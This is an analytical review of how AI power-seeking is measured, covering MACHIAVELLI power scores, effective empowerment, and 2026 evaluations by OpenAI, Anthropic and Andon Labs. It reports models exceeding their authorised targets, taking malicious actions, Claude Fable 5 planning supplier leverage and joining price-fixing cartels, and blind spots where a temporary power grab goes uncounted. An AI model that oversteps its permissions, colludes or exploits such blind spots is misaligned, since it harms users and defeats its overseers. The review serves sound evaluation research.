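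*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how power is scored. Power is the ability to influence the state of the world, and it has four components: physical energy in watts, money, influence on others' well-being, and social influence. The score is the sum of these four amounts over all scenes in a playthrough, averaged over several playthroughs and rescaled so that an agent choosing at random gets 100.

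The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports the original work's main finding that agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical constraints were the best at achieving their goals and behaved unethically most often. Mujtaba and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran agents on ten of the games.

| Agent | Game points | Power score |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained only to score points | 29.7 | 163.7 |
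| Trained with a penalty for harmful actions | 27.7 | 106.3 |
| Trained for points, then steered half by ethical classifiers | 15.6 | 96.4 |
| Steered entirely by the classifiers | 11.9 | 87.9 |

The penalty in the third row removed about 90 per cent of the trained agent's excess power over the random agent, but only about 11 per cent of its lead in points. The trained agent therefore needed little of the extra power to win points. The last agent has the lowest power score, but it does no better at the games than random choice. Mujtaba and colleagues included agents based on LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, but these also scored close to random on both points and power, so their results provide very little evidence about current models.

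Because the score is a total over scenes, a longer playthrough gives an agent more chances to add to it. The score also depends on how losses are counted, and the formula doesn't specify whether the "scalar measure" it uses for each scene can be negative. If a theft counts as +5 and burning the money as −5, they cancel, but if the measure is the size of the effect, they add up to 10.

### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

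Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate how much information an agent's action gives about a later state, beyond what the present state gives, and average this over the states the agent visits. They draw the later state at random, with states closer to the present more likely. They do not list kinds of power in advance.

Ordinary empowerment takes the maximum over all the ways an agent could act. Song and colleagues instead define "effective empowerment", which uses how the agent actually acts. An administrator who could delete every file but always does the same thing has high ordinary empowerment and zero effective empowerment. The measure therefore works only if agents behave in varied ways, so the researchers give them many different tasks.

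Text creates a further difficulty because different wordings can describe the same state, such as "the agent is at (1, 2)" and "located at x = 1, y = 2". The researchers' program, EELMA, converts text into lists of numbers in which similar descriptions are close together. It then learns to score how well a present observation matches a later one, both with and without knowledge of the action. The average difference between the two scores is its estimate of effective empowerment. In simple games where the researchers could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the rank correlation between the estimates and the calculated values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

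Effective empowerment mostly tracks ability. When agents in a gridworld could no longer reason step by step before acting, it fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. On WebArena, a test that uses copies of real websites, its rank correlation with reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four sites, but the fourth showed no clear relationship. Some high scores came from failure in customer-service tasks that all the models did badly, because the smaller models made up invalid commands and the variety of error messages looked like influence.

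In the experiment closest to power-seeking, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so agents had to find and enter a username and password before starting their tasks. GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details had an average score of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. The score approximates mutual information, which is never negative, so the negative value is an approximation error. The difference between valid and invalid details was clear for passwords, but for usernames it could easily have been chance.

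This shows that the method can find a step that opens up new possibilities without prior information that logins matter. The agents' instructions included where to find the login details, and the agents needed to log in to do their work, so the result doesn't show that the step was improper. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent is power-seeking.

### What evaluations in 2026 record

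Developers' own tests in 2026 mostly check whether a model exceeded its permission, and less often measure how much power it gained. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a report on the safety of a family of models, found that they were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These are yes-or-no rates, and a result of zero in a finite test doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra would never do it.

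OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and counted flags for misaligned behaviour by severity. Astra received about half as many higher-severity flags as Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical online post, objects that flags at the two lower severity levels were almost equally common in both models. The post takes this as a sign that training suppressed the worst behaviour without fixing its cause. The counts fit that explanation, but they also fit training that put more effort into the most serious problems. The post adds that the UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra take malicious actions in up to 12 per cent of simulated runs when it was unclear whether internet access was allowed. A yes-or-no rate for exceeding permission thus depends on how clear the permission is.

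Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares models using scores from an AI judge. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of its method, describes 2,300 sessions per model, in which one AI model probes the model under test in simulated situations and another scores its behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on this audit and reported "a slight regression" in overall misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5.1.

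Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) uses the word "power-seeking" for the behaviour of several Claude models that ran a simulated vending-machine business. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* gives an example in which Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could control prices. It also reports that, when running a simulated business, Fable 5 joined a price-fixing cartel in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If both models had the same underlying rate of joining, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten.

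These tests would give different results for a temporary gain of power. Suppose an agent has permission to use one folder. Early in a 50-step run, it obtains unauthorised administrator rights, then gives them up two steps later without using them.

| Test | Form of the result | Would the episode count? |
|---|---|---|
| MACHIAVELLI's power score | measured total | not if the loss cancels the gain |
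| Effective empowerment | measured amount in bits | only a little, because the rights had almost no effect on later states |
| OpenAI's test of authorised targets | yes-or-no rate | yes, if going beyond the target once is enough |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | number of flags at each severity | yes, at a severity that depends on how strongly a user would object |
| Anthropic's audit | judge's scores | probably, but the judge decides how much |
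| The count of price-fixing cartels in business simulations | yes-or-no rate | the equivalent, a cartel that soon broke up, would count |

A yes-or-no rate registers the episode most reliably, but it would be the same if the agent had kept the rights until the end. A judge can account for the difference, although averaging the scores may then hide it. On a scale from 1 to 10, for example, one session scored 10 among 2,299 scored 1 raises the average by only 0.004.

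If the agent had permission to take the administrator rights, its power would rise just as much, but it would pass the test of authorised targets. The two measured quantities would stay the same because they don't depend on permission.

Most of these tests also examine one agent at a time. In research Anthropic published in 2026, teams of AI agents found solutions that were more effective but less ethical than those of agents working alone. Even without such an effect, low rates for individual agents can combine into a high rate for a team. If each of ten agents exceeds its permission in 5 per cent of runs, independently of the others, at least one will do so in about 40 per cent of the team's runs.
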